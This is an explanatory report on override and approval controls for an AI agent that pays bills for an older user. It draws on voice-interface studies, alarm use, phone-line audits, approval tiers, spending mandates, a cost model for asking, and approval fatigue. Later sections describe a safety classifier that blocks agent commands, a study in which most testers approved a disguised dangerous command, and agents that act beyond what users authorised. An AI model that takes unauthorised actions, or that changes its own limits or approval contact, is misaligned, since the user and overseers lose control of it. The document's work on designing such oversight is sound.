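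Another driver entered his salary as 80,000 rupees a month instead of 8,000. He noticed at once, pressed the cancel key on his phone and believed he had corrected the figure, but the key did not change his answer. This is the closest example in these studies to a failed override, because he knew what he wanted to undo and pressed a key labelled for that purpose. Salary was also one of the questions with a read-back, but the error still went uncorrected.

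When only each driver's first interview is counted, IVR interviews averaged 14 minutes 12 seconds and operator interviews 6 minutes 3 seconds. The IVR also needed a person to spend half a minute explaining what was about to happen. The recorded prompts alone lasted more than 12 minutes.

To compare costs, Chakraborty and colleagues divided the cost of an IVR interview by the cost of a live one:

cost ratio = 0.083 + 2.35 × p / (o + p)

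Here p is the price of a minute of phone time and o is the price of a minute of the operator's time. The 0.083 represents the human introduction, and the 2.35 is how many times as long the IVR interview lasted. In India in 2012, operator time cost about 2.9 times as much per minute as phone time. This gives a ratio of 0.69, so the IVR was 31% cheaper before setup costs.

That figure also leaves out the people who hung up because of the IVR's interface, six of the 26 who had the chance to complete it. Five did not understand a question or did not know how to answer it, and gave up after the IVR had repeated it several times. The sixth could not find the keypad on his touch-screen phone during the call. The researchers point out that an organisation would need a live interviewer to phone these people. Adding six live interviews for every 26 people reduces the saving to between 8% and 24%, depending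 on how long each person stayed on the IVR call before hanging up.

Where phone time costs almost nothing compared with wages, the same formula puts the cost of the IVR at about a twelfth of the operator's. Nearly three-quarters of that cost would then be for live interviews with people who got stuck, so a company looking for savings would cut those interviews first.

### Keypad or speech

*A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) tested 45 farmers in rural Gujarat on Avaaj Otalo, a phone service with farming announcements, old radio programmes and a place to record questions. Nearly three-quarters of the farmers had less than an eighth-grade education. Some used the keypad and others spoke single words such as "radio". Those who used the keypad completed 74% of their tasks, compared with 61% for those who spoke, a statistically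 significant difference.

The software recognised 94% of spoken commands. Speakers completed 67% of tasks when it made no recognition errors, but only 42% when it made one or more, even though it fell back on simple yes-or-no questions when it could not recognise what they said. Farmers also found it unnatural to speak in single words.

The same year, Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues (2009) reported the opposite in *Speech vs. touch-tone*. Among community health workers in Pakistan, a well-designed speech interface significantly outperformed the keypad, both for people with low literacy and for those who read well. Grover, Plauche and colleagues (2009) tested both interfaces in Botswana for *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems* and found that users preferred the keypad. Patel and colleagues compared the three studies in slides on their own work, and Lerer, Ward and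 Amarasinghe (2010) add details of how each team prepared its participants in *Evaluation of IVR Data Collection UIs for Untrained Rural Users*.

| Study | Who recognised the speech | Preparation | Which input did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, India | Software, 94% accurate | A spoken explanation | Keypad |
| Sherwani and colleagues, Pakistan | Software, 93% accurate | Practice tasks with an instructor | Speech |
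| Grover and colleagues, Botswana | A hidden human | A five-minute video | No significant difference |

The software was about equally accurate in India and Pakistan, so accuracy can't explain why the results differ. The most likely explanation is practice. *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* (2021), a survey of the field, also reports that the Pakistani project's speech interface worked well once people had guided the health workers through it. But no team gave half its participants training and compared them with the rest, so this explanation remains an inference.

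The Gujarat test also made the keypad unusually easy to use. The farmers sat in a quiet room, mostly at a landline phone, and a few used a mobile with a headset so they could keep the keys in view. Joan holds her phone to her ear, so she has to move it away to press a key and may miss the end of the instruction.

Lerer and colleagues ran an automated survey that phoned more than 150 teachers in rural Uganda. The teachers were educated, but most had never used an IVR. When the recording asked them to press 1 to begin, 55% of the 20 who received that version failed to do it, and only 8% completed the survey. The team then stopped using the keypad and recorded whatever the teachers said after a beep. They later shortened the prompts, made them conversational and had a Ugandan speak them, and 63% of the 49 teachers who got the last version completed the survey.

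Several things changed between those two versions, so the poorer results can't be attributed to the keypad alone. Recording an answer is also easier than recognising one. Still, some callers may be unable to use a keypad exit, even if it works on any phone.

The Uganda case is also the only one of these in which the machine called the person, as a background agent would have to do. Volunteers who had not received a text message beforehand could not understand the call, but a text warning would not help Joan. Other volunteers said "Hello? Hello?" to get the speaker's attention and talked over the instructions. The team added a chime and a plain statement that the call was a recording.

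A builder can accept both keypad and spoken input. Patel and colleagues report that when Avaaj Otalo opened to 50 farmers, 70% of the first month's calls used the keypad, but a large minority did not. An exit that accepts both zero and a spoken request takes little more work to build than one that accepts either alone.

### FormBharo and the caller it cannot understand

Language models now let callers answer in whole sentences, which removes one of the farmers' complaints. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) describe a voice agent that fills in an enrolment form over the phone. They are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, a charity that runs health programmes by mobile phone for mothers and children. The callers are low-income, Hindi-speaking women who are pregnant or have recently given birth. Until now, frontline health workers have enrolled women like these one at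 a time.

In FormBharo, speech-recognition software transcribes each answer, and a language model picks out the values the form needs. Fixed rules, which the language models cannot change, then check those values and determine whether to ask again and which question comes next. A second language model words the question, and a synthetic voice speaks it.

Dalmia and colleagues give no completion or error rates from the pilot. Their figures come from 960 simulated calls, which they assembled from scripted answers that five women recorded in Hindi. Some recordings had background noise, a distant microphone or unusually fast or slow speech. The language model they chose for extracting answers filled every field correctly when given perfect transcripts. With the speech software's transcripts, it filled 92.5% correctly, an average of about one wrong field per 12-field form, so its errors came from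 mistakes in transcription. Another model's accuracy fell from 99.6% with perfect transcripts to 58.7% with the software's.

If FormBharo can't get a valid answer, it asks again, up to a limit that depends on the question. After that it skips some fields, such as the caller's name or the name of her clinic. For others, such as her district, whether she is pregnant or her baby's date of birth, it ends the call and marks the form incomplete. Dalmia and colleagues describe no transfer to a health worker at this point. A woman whose accent the software can't recognize will hear the same question several times and then be cut off, even though she may badly need the service. ARMMAN could use the incomplete forms as a list of people to ring back, which would be a slow form of escalation, but the paper mentions no such arrangement.

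FormBharo also omits the read-back that helped the drivers. When the researchers graded its replies, they marked a reply down for repeating the caller's answer. This probably keeps calls short, but it also means nobody checks a misheard phone number with the caller. The rules check that the number has ten digits, so a number with one wrong digit passes. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that wrong data could delay or deny care, and say large-scale use will need ways to confirm or correct it. Reading answers back is the best-supported way to confirm phone numbers and dates.

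The simulated callers are also more cooperative than real ones. They either give a well-formed answer or say they don't know. None corrects herself halfway, says the agent has made a mistake or asks to speak to a person, so the 92.5% doesn't measure how FormBharo would respond to callers who do these things.

Some newer systems do involve people. ASHABot, a chatbot in India, sends nurses the questions it cannot answer, but it serves community health workers rather than patients on basic phones. There appear to be no public figures on how often automated phone services for people with low literacy transfer callers to a human, or on how those callers fare afterwards.

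### How far the numbers can be trusted

The samples are small, but the case against text is much firmer than any ranking of the alternatives. If none of 20 people can use a written menu, the true success rate among similar people is unlikely to exceed 14%. But if 13 of 18 people complete a task by speech, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%.

The age of the technology matters mainly for the dispute over speech. The Indian and Pakistani teams used speech recognisers built for another language and limited callers to a few commands, so their percentages are weak evidence of how a modern voice agent would perform. The findings about nested menus, unfamiliar keys and reading back don't depend on speech recognition, and I see no reason to think they no longer hold.

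None of the studies asked participants to override anything, which is the most serious gap in this evidence. Participants sent money to an imaginary relative, answered questions or looked up farming advice. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an undo key and a help key after watching drivers get stuck, but did not test either.

### Rules for override

Five rules follow for anyone building controls that Joan could use. Researchers have tested parts of some of these rules on ordinary tasks, but applying any of them to override is an inference.

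- **Never rely on text alone.** Measured for sending money, where nobody succeeded with written menus. The step to override is short, because refusing a payment by text takes the same reading as making one. Medhi and colleagues found that almost everybody could pick out the numbers in a text-message receipt, so a text can usefully repeat an amount that Joan has already heard, but it can't ask her to decide.

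- **Ask for one decision at a time, and name the action in each option.** Inferred. There is good evidence against nested menus, but less against offering several options at once. The drivers made no errors on multiple-choice questions with three or four options and seven on yes-or-no questions. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that the wording was responsible, because each multiple-choice option stated what it meant, while "press 1 for yes" left the driver to remember the question. A builder could therefore write "To stop this payment, press 1. To let it go ahead, press 2."

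- **Read back amounts, account numbers and dates.** Measured for numbers entered on a keypad, where it prevented 12 of 32 errors. For approvals it is inferred, and the driver who kept pressing 1 shows how it could backfire. The agent should ignore the keypad until it has spoken the amount and the payee. It should also say aloud whether a stop has worked, because a user may assume that it has, as the man with the cancel key did.

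- **Bring in a human when the person is stuck, without waiting for her to ask.** Partly measured: drivers finished sooner with an operator, and trained staff made about a tenth as many errors with one. That a transfer would rescue a confused caller is inferred. Repeated silence is a good trigger, since drivers often went quiet before giving up, and six of the IVR's 20 errors were silences in reply to open questions. An agent that took Joan's silence for consent could be acting on her confusion.

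- **Let people practise.** Inferred from the studies in Pakistan and Bangalore, and supported by the farmers, whose success with the keypad rose markedly between their first task and their third, although the tasks got harder. When Joan first gets her agent, somebody could have it propose a small payment and ask her to refuse it. She would then have used the control once before she needed it.

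## Evidence from older people using phone services and assistive devices

Practising a refusal would teach Joan how to use the control, but she might still not use it when something went wrong. Personal alarms offer the best evidence on this, because older people have had them for decades and there is little to learn, with no menus and nothing to read. The wearer presses a button on a pendant, a unit in her home phones a call centre, and an operator speaks to her through the unit's loudspeaker.

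### Alarms that people had and did not press

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year, most of them in Cambridge, England. Sixty-six of them fell, for a total of 265 falls. In 143 of those falls the person was alone and could not get up without help. In 141 of the 143, the person had a pendant alarm or a call bell fixed in the room.

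They used the alarm in 28 of those 141 falls and left it unused in the other 80%. But nearly half of the falls happened in care homes and hospitals, where staff are likely to come past anyway, and people there didn't use the alarm in 94% of falls. In people's own homes and in sheltered flats, which have wardens on call, it went unused in 51 of 75 falls (68%).

In 37 of the 113 falls without a call, the person lay on the floor for more than an hour. Among the 28 falls where someone did call, this happened once or perhaps twice. The one certain case was a care-home resident who needed over an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell. People who called may have been fitter or clearer-headed than those who didn't, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the alarm. Not using the alarm wasn't always a mistake, since most people who didn't call were off the floor within an hour, but the alarm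 almost always worked when someone used it.

People gave such different reasons that no single change to the button would address them all. One woman refused to have a pendant because she expected to set it off by accident. According to her daughter, she often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off in case she pulled the alarm cord instead. Others owned a pendant but hung it on a chair. One person took their pendant off at bedtime, put it on the bedside table, then fell while undressing and spent the night on the floor.

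Some people wore the alarm but chose not to press it. One feared that the ambulance crew would take her to hospital, and another wanted to get up unaided and found it annoying to need help. A few tried to call for help and failed, or assumed they would fail. A power cut the day before had disabled one man's pendant. A woman who fell on the pavement outside her flat didn't think hers would work in the street, so she didn't try it. A carer found another woman confused on the floor, convinced that she had already set the alarm off.

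Most of these have a counterpart in Joan's situation. A stop control that works only from her landline can't be used at the shops, and one that fails without warning is like the pendant after the power cut. The woman who thought she had called needed the same spoken confirmation as the driver with the cancel key. If stopping one payment means shutting down the whole agent, Joan has a reason to hesitate, much like people who don't call for help because they fear being taken to hospital. That fear isn't always realistic. *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently* cites a review of studies in which between 11% and 56% of older people who called an ambulance after a fall did not need to go to hospital. A service that offered to lift people up and leave them at home might get more calls, and the equivalent for Joan is a way to stop one payment without shutting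 down the agent.

The comparison understates the problem with a background agent in one respect. A person on the floor usually knows that something is wrong, but Joan may not know that a payment is about to leave her account, so her chance to object can pass before any of these reasons applies.

### Devices that call by themselves

Severe cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor. After adjusting for age, sex and mobility, Fleming and Brayne estimated that it multiplied the odds by about eight (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 31.0). They think the most impaired people are probably the least likely to summon help, and suggest automatic fall detectors for this group, but they did not test any.

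A typical detector is a pendant with a motion sensor. When its software detects a sudden drop and an impact, often followed by stillness, it places the call without anyone pressing a button. It can miss a person who slides slowly down a wall, or register a pendant dropped in the sink as a fall.

False alarms matter because falls are rare compared with everything else a person does in a day. The people in Cambridge averaged 2.4 falls a year each. Suppose a detector catches 80% of falls, giving 1.9 correct alarms a year, and also goes off wrongly once a month. The share of false alarms is then:

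12 / (12 + 1.9) = 86%

If the detector gives only two false alarms a year, the share of its alarms that are false drops to about half. The 80% and both false-alarm rates are illustrative assumptions, and real values depend on the device and how the wearer moves. But even a detector that seldom errs can produce mostly false alarms.

The operator makes false alarms tolerable by speaking to the wearer before sending anyone, so a false alarm leads to a short conversation instead of an ambulance. If nobody answers, she normally sends help, whereas a badly designed agent would take silence as permission to go ahead. The check can fail because a person who gets a dozen needless calls a year may start saying "I'm fine" without thinking, and someone with dementia may say it while still on the floor after a fall.

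An agent could use the same arrangement, holding an unusual payment while a human phones Joan. But unlike a fall sensor, which can measure movement, the agent would have no way to detect Joan's objection before she heard about the payment. It would have to rely on signs in the transaction itself, such as a new payee or a bill three times the usual size.

A person can also make contact on a schedule, without waiting for a button or a sensor. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *服务套餐示例*, a list of sample service packages for older residents, includes a 40-yuan monthly package for people over 80 who live alone, which combines emergency calling with two "proactive care" contacts a week. The 10-yuan package for people aged 60 to 79 has no such contacts. If someone phoned Joan every week and went through her agent's payments with her, she could catch a mistake that no detector had flagged. The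 delay of up to a week would still let her cancel a subscription, but it would be too late to recover money sent to a fraudster.

### Straight to a person, by age

In December 2020, China's industry ministry launched a "one-click call" service that connects people over 65 directly to a human when they ring a customer-service number. At Shanghai Telecom, these callers skip both the recorded prompts and the number choices. With a service like this, Joan would not need to know that she could leave the automated system, remember a phrase or wait for the right option.

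The published figures measure how many people or calls the services handled. *Measures lift quality of life for the elderly* (Cheng, 2021) reports a ministry official's claim that over 70 million older people had used the service in its first year. Shanghai Telecom had connected more than 2.24 million calls from customers over 65 by the end of April 2022, according to Wenhui Daily (2022). The ministry and the company were each describing their own work, and neither figure measures how long callers waited for a human or whether anyone solved their problem.

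It is also unclear how widely the service applies. The Chinese government's *促进数字技术适老化高质量发展工作方案*, a December 2023 plan to make digital technology easier for older people, has officials "guide" internet companies to set up direct lines, which is weaker than requiring them. Huanqiu's *事关自动续费提醒、二次号码“一键解绑* (2025) reports that the telecom industry included the same one-key access among ten public pledges in May 2025. Coverage may still have been patchy more than four years after the launch, or the industry may just have been renewing a popular promise. The *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*, an annual bulletin on ageing from China's Ministry of Civil Affairs, counts 3,092 adapted websites and apps and 223.65 million people aged 65 or over, but gives no number for the direct lines.

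Age is a crude way to decide who skips the menu. Joan qualifies at 76, but a 50-year-old man who can't read doesn't, and a retired software engineer is put through to a person even though he may prefer the menu. If the company uses the registered subscriber's age, an older woman whose phone is in her son's name also gets the menu. The provider of Joan's agent could avoid these problems by recording a preference for her number, so that any call from it goes to a person.

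### Waiting for a person at US Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, has come to rely more on automation. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, covers the agency's national phone line for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month that year, up from about 300,000 a month the year before, though the auditors did not check the earlier figure. The new system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions.

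| Outcome of the call | Calls (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 | 37% |
| Staff handled it | 33 | 35% |
| Abandoned, including failed callbacks | 23 | 25% |
| Busy message | 3 | 3% |

These figures come from the agency's own phone system, and the auditors recalculated the monthly ones. They do not compare outcomes for older and younger callers. A "handled" call also did not necessarily resolve the caller's issue. Of the callers who answered a survey question after speaking to staff, 87% said the first contact had settled their issue. The agency doesn't offer that survey to people who only reached automation, so there is no comparable figure for the 35 million calls in the first row. Like the containment rate, that row may include people who gave up.

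Callers can ask for a callback if they expect to wait more than five minutes, and most callers who reached staff had done so. The agency's published "average speed of answer" was 15 minutes for the year, but that figure counts anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callbacks took 108.6 minutes on average. Counting both time on hold and time waiting for a callback, people who reached staff waited roughly an hour and a half on average.

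The Social Security Administration (2025) responded to the audit by announcing that the auditors had found its figures accurate and that the average wait had dropped from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. The auditors did confirm the calculation, and service improved, but the agency used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). In June the published figure was 13.3 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited 64.5. GovCIO Media's *Inside SSA's Digital First Strategy to Modernize Services* reports the agency's claim of an 8-minute average wait for February 2026, which also understates time on hold if the agency still counts callbacks as zero.

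A callback is easier on the caller than an hour of hold music, but it brings back the problem of being reachable. The system tries three times, and if nobody answers, the agency counts the call as abandoned. The agency also cancels any callback that staff haven't made by the end of the day. If Joan were trying to stop a payment, she could wait by the phone all afternoon and have to start again in the morning.

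Some callers never reached the queue. *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash* (Tahir, 2025) describes John McGing, who called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The chatbot gave stock answers to other questions, and pressing a key did nothing. Senators complained of similar reports in a letter covered by Government Executive (2025). These accounts show that the fault occurred, but not how often. Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested the chatbot under President Biden and shelved it (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*).

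The published wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, its largest percentage drop of the year, when the agency moved about 1,000 field-office employees onto the phones. The auditors also credit the new phone system, and they did not examine how the move affected the field offices. Callers who reach somebody may still not get their issue resolved. In *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a survey of advocates who represent claimants, nearly half said they could rarely or never resolve a client's issue with one contact. Advocates probably see the harder cases, so ordinary callers should be able to resolve their issues in one contact more often.

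### What older people say they want

*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews what older people have told researchers about AI agents, mostly voice assistants for health. Many preferred an agent that waits to be asked, so that they could decide whether to engage with it. Some liked unprompted help, such as reminders to exercise, but insisted on being able to turn it off. They also wanted to be able to shut the agent down completely and to control what information it shared about them, particularly with healthcare providers.

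These are stated wishes, and nobody observed the same people trying to act on them. A person can want an off switch and still forget where it is, just as alarm owners left their alarms hanging on chairs. The unused alarms are still consistent with older people caring about control. Several people in Cambridge did not use theirs because they wanted to stay in charge and feared that whoever answered would take over.

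What older people want also depends on what else is available to them. In one of the studies An cites, a hidden person played a voice assistant for low-income older people. Because seeing a doctor cost so much, the participants were willing to accept its health recommendations, as long as it made clear that the advice came from verified sources. Someone with easy access to a doctor might have wanted more control. Answers about power switches and exercise reminders are even weaker evidence for an agent that pays bills, because switching it off can mean a missed payment.

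People can want control without wanting to do everything themselves. An describes relational autonomy, an idea from feminist philosophy that a person still exercises her autonomy when she hands a task to someone who will carry out her decision. Chandra and Navneet (2025) add in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* that the user must choose what to hand over and always be able to take it back. By that standard, Joan keeps her autonomy when she lets an agent pay her electricity bill, as long as she can stop it from paying a bill she disputes.

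### Hearing, memory, speech and hands

Older users have different needs, though designers often treat them as one group. An engineer quoted in China Services Info's *China launches campaign to make smart devices more friendly to seniors* lists failing sight, hearing and touch, along with declining cognition and comprehension. Each can prevent an override at a different point, and fixing one may not help with another. The remedies below are design inferences, not trial results.

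| Difficulty | How the override fails | What could help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | She misses the ring, or mishears the amount | A flashing or vibrating phone; slower, louder speech; a repeat key | A longer explanation |
| Memory | She forgets that the control exists, or what she agreed to | The same key every time; a spoken reminder in each call; limits that apply without her | A louder voice |
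| Speech | The software can't recognise "stop" | A keypress; a human who has time to listen | Asking her to say it again |
| Dexterity | She presses the wrong key, presses twice or runs out of time | A spoken command; large keys; no time limit | More digits to enter |

A remedy that helps one person can shut out another. Replacing keys with speech helps a woman with a tremor but shuts out a man whose speech is slurred after a stroke. A text message helps someone who is deaf and can read, but if Joan lost her hearing, she could use neither the call nor the text. One of the sample packages in Shanghai, which customers use by phoning from their own handsets, excludes older people who are deaf and cannot speak. A direct line to a human is no better for them than a menu, because both require a voice call.

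A builder could offer keypad input, speech input and a human operator on every call, which would cover most individual difficulties. These options don't help with memory problems, because all three depend on Joan realising that she should object. A spending limit she set earlier works even when she has forgotten about it.

### A carer's help and the user's authority

When a person can't work a control reliably, someone else can work it for them, but that helper can then also overrule their choices. Suppose Joan's agent sends every payment to her daughter, Ruth, for approval. Ruth reads well, answers her phone and would probably spot a fraud sooner than Joan. But Ruth also thinks Joan is too generous to a neighbour, and she could stop Joan from giving her own money to this friend.

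The people in Cambridge show why carers and users may disagree even when both mean well. A relative who fears a night on the floor wants the alarm to go off at the slightest doubt, while the person wearing it may fear going to hospital more than lying on the floor. Fleming and Brayne note that with video cameras in some American care homes, safety and the duty of care similarly conflict with privacy and dignity. Carers and users may also disagree about what information to share. One participant in the research that An describes wanted agents to tell others that she was a happy person, but a worried daughter would need other information more.

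It helps to separate three powers that a single carer login tends to combine: seeing what the agent does, stopping it, and deciding in Joan's place. Joan might let Ruth see unpaid bills but not gifts. She might also let Ruth hold a payment to a new payee for a day, with a call to Joan in the meantime, but keep the power to release it for herself. Ruth could not approve payments or raise the limits unless Joan let her. The power to hold payments is safer to share than the power to make them, since a carer who wants to steal gains little from a hold, though holding the pharmacy's bill could still do harm.

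A fraudster who has persuaded Joan to send money will sometimes persuade her to release it as well. A day's delay and a conversation with a human still give her a chance to reconsider. The alternative is to take the decision from her every time to protect her from the occasional bad one. The choice should stay hers while she understands what she is choosing. If she later develops severe dementia, someone with legal authority will have to decide for her and should use the preferences she recorded earlier as a guide.

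A provider shouldn't make that judgement from the agent's logs, because three unanswered calls and a wrong keypress might mean either that Joan's memory is failing or that she needs a louder phone.

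## Deciding which actions need approval and when the agent should ask

Somebody has to decide beforehand which actions need Joan's approval, and the agent needs a rule for the cases nobody foresaw. If it phoned her about everything it did, even checking a balance, the calls would wear her out, and after a few weeks she would probably say yes to whatever it proposed. But if it never asked, she would learn of a wrong payment from her bank.

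### Sorting the agent's actions

The builder should start the list of actions from what the agent's access lets it do, which is usually more than its job requires. Joan's agent logs in to her bank account to pay bills, but the same login may also let it add a payee, order a card or change her phone number.

For each action, the builder estimates how much Joan could lose if it were wrong, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone else would suffer the consequences. The builder then assigns it to one of four groups. Harmless actions go under "act", and the agent takes them without asking and keeps a record. Under "act and report", it goes ahead and tells Joan afterwards, and under "ask first", it waits for her approval. It can't take actions in the "never" group even if Joan approves them. If she wants one done, she does it herself or through someone she trusts.

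| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Who else bears it? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a balance or an old bill | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Act |
| Renew an unchanged prescription | A small charge | Sometimes | Nobody | Act and report |
| Pay the electricity company's usual account about the usual amount | An overpayment | Usually, as a credit | Nobody | Act and report |
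| Pay somebody new | The whole sum | Often not | Usually nobody | Ask first |
| Write to a neighbour in Joan's name | Embarrassment or a quarrel | No | The neighbour | Ask first |
| Raise its own spending limit, or change the number it calls for approval | Everything in the account | Probably too late | Perhaps her family | Never |

These groupings are judgements, and another builder might put some actions in a different group. The prescription is in its group because failing to renew it could hurt Joan more than renewing it wrongly, so a missed call shouldn't delay it. The last row is "never" because every other approval depends on the number the agent calls. An agent that could change that number could get its approvals from somebody else.

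Programmers already use a system that sorts actions this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can run without asking its user about each step. The agent reads and searches files automatically. It also edits files in the project folder automatically, because the programmer can review and reverse those edits later. A separate AI model, called a classifier, examines every other action and allows or blocks it. By default, the classifier has more than twenty blocking rules, which cover irreversible losses, weakened security, dealings with untrusted outsiders, and acts that skip a review or affect other people.

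Actions can't be sorted by name alone. In one incident from the company's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. The user had authorised a cancellation but hadn't chosen that job. Joan's agent therefore needs separate rows for paying the account she named and paying the account that looks most like it.

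Whether an action needs approval also depends on its destination. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), uploading the same code can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, so the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Likewise, the agent should pay the electricity company under "act and report" only while the account number matches the one Joan approved. If a letter announces new bank details, the payment moves to "ask first", because fraudsters also send such letters.

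### Limits set in advance

A limit can protect Joan while she sleeps, but only if she sets it correctly. Suppose she allows payments of up to $100 each and sets no total. A faulty agent could pay the same $90 bill ten times, spending $900, without breaking the rule. If she also set a monthly cap of $250, the agent would have to stop after two payments, one of which she owed.

Joan needs both a list of named payees and a cap set somewhat above her usual highest bill. If her electricity bill ranges from $60 in summer to $140 in winter, a $100 cap would make the agent ask for approval every cold month. A $160 cap would avoid those requests but still make it ask about a $240 bill.

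Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing such limits into a specification separate from the agent. Software between the agent and its tools enforces the limits and pauses the work at chosen checkpoints until a human gives permission. Their prototype of selected parts shows that the design can run, but it doesn't show whether users would set sensible limits. Joan's bank is probably the best place to enforce a cap, because a fault at the agent's provider couldn't remove it there.

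Payment firms have begun to record this kind of authority in a standard form. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, covers purchases that an agent makes from a merchant. It uses mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later tampering. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and a Payment Mandate covers the money. (Older articles describe an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, from an earlier version.)

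If the user is present, she sees the finished checkout and approves it along with the payment. If she will be absent, she approves "open" mandates beforehand, which set constraints on the purchase. The vendor Eco explains that the open Checkout Mandate can name the permitted merchants and items. The open Payment Mandate can set a budget and the permitted means of payment, according to AP2's documentation. The agent later chooses a specific purchase that meets those constraints and approves the "closed" mandates for it on her behalf. Whoever verifies the transaction receives closed mandates in both cases.

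This gives both sides good evidence in a dispute about what the user authorised. But it gives her no further chance to object, and an agent can misread her wishes while satisfying every constraint. A mandate for groceries with a $40 budget would have permitted the $31 eggs that OpenAI's agent bought for the journalist. Somebody would also have to read the constraints aloud to Joan before she approved them. Her agent pays from a bank account, and an earlier version of AP2's documentation listed real-time bank transfers only as future work.

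A prepaid account may suit Joan better. VentureBeat contrasts AP2 with Skyfire, a start-up that lets users put money into a separate account for an agent, with spending limits. If she moved $250 a month into such an account, the agent couldn't lose more than that, and nobody would have to interpret a mandate. But an unusually large but correct bill would fail until she added money.

### When a question is worth its cost

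Within the limits, the agent still has to decide whether a particular payment justifies a call. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors the user would catch if asked, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user bears the cost c and also suffers the errors she fails to catch, which come to p × L × (1 − d). Asking is cheaper when

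c + p × L × (1 − d) < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × d > c

Suppose that Joan's agent gets 2% of payments wrong and that she would catch 70% of the errors. Suppose also that a question costs $0.80, made up of two minutes of her time at $15 an hour and $0.30 for the call and the average delay. All these values are illustrative. The loss at which asking breaks even is

L = c / (p × d) = 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.7) ≈ $57

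The agent should therefore call her about a payment if she could lose $60 on it, but not if she could lose only $40. If approval fatigue sets in and she catches only 10% of errors, the break-even loss rises to $400. The agent should then no longer call about a possible $300 loss, because she is too unlikely to catch the error for the call to be worthwhile.

Here L means the loss that remains after any correction, so it can be much smaller than the payment. If the electricity company would credit a $140 overpayment to Joan's next bill, she loses only the use of the money for a month. L should also include other people's losses, because otherwise the agent will never ask before it takes somebody else's place on a waitlist.

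The chance of error varies from one payment to the next. For a regular bill it might be 0.5%, so the break-even loss is about $229. For a payee the agent has never dealt with it might be 10%, so a call is justified when the possible loss is more than about $11. If a builder uses one average for both, the agent will ask too often about regular bills and not often enough about new payees.

Delay can account for most of the cost of asking. If waiting for Joan's answer might make her tablets late, and that risk raises c to $10, the break-even loss for a prescription renewal rises to about $714. Joan may also refuse a correct action. If she refuses 3% of correct payments and each refusal brings a $25 late fee, each question costs an extra 0.98 × 0.03 × $25, or about $0.74. That nearly doubles the original break-even loss, to about $110.

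The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing $100 as equal to a 1% chance of losing $1,000, but Joan may consider the second worse if the $1,000 is her rent. A cap on possible losses handles this better than asking her, because it rules out the large loss even on a day when she would have said yes.

### Approval fatigue

The calculation above treats each question separately, but every extra question can make a person less careful with the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a month for a small shop, 95 with $20 at risk and five with $500 at risk, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. Asking the owner about all of them costs $80. If that many questions cut d to 0.1, she prevents 0.02 × 0.1 × $4,400 = $8.80 of expected loss. Asking about only the five large payments costs $4, and if she still catches 70% of errors, she prevents $35 of expected loss.

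Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode has the most detailed evidence on how people handle frequent requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar action. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. More tellingly, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted an error, but they must have considered it.

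To measure how many errors people catch, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to describe a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

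Those refusal rates can stand in for d, with the other values as before:

| Share of errors caught (d) | Source of the value | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Illustrative, attentive user | $57 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | $235 |
| 13.6% | All testers | $294 |
| 10% | Illustrative, approval fatigue | $400 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more requests | $800 |

These measured values are probably too low for Joan. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, while she would hear perhaps two requests a month about her own money. Nobody appears to have measured how many wrong payments older people catch over the phone, but a designer who assumes 70% still needs some evidence for it.

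The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), so the human check would have added almost nothing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, because the classifier lets customers run its agent for longer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking for approval doesn't keep people safe, but he points out that 11% of dangerous commands got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden malicious instructions.

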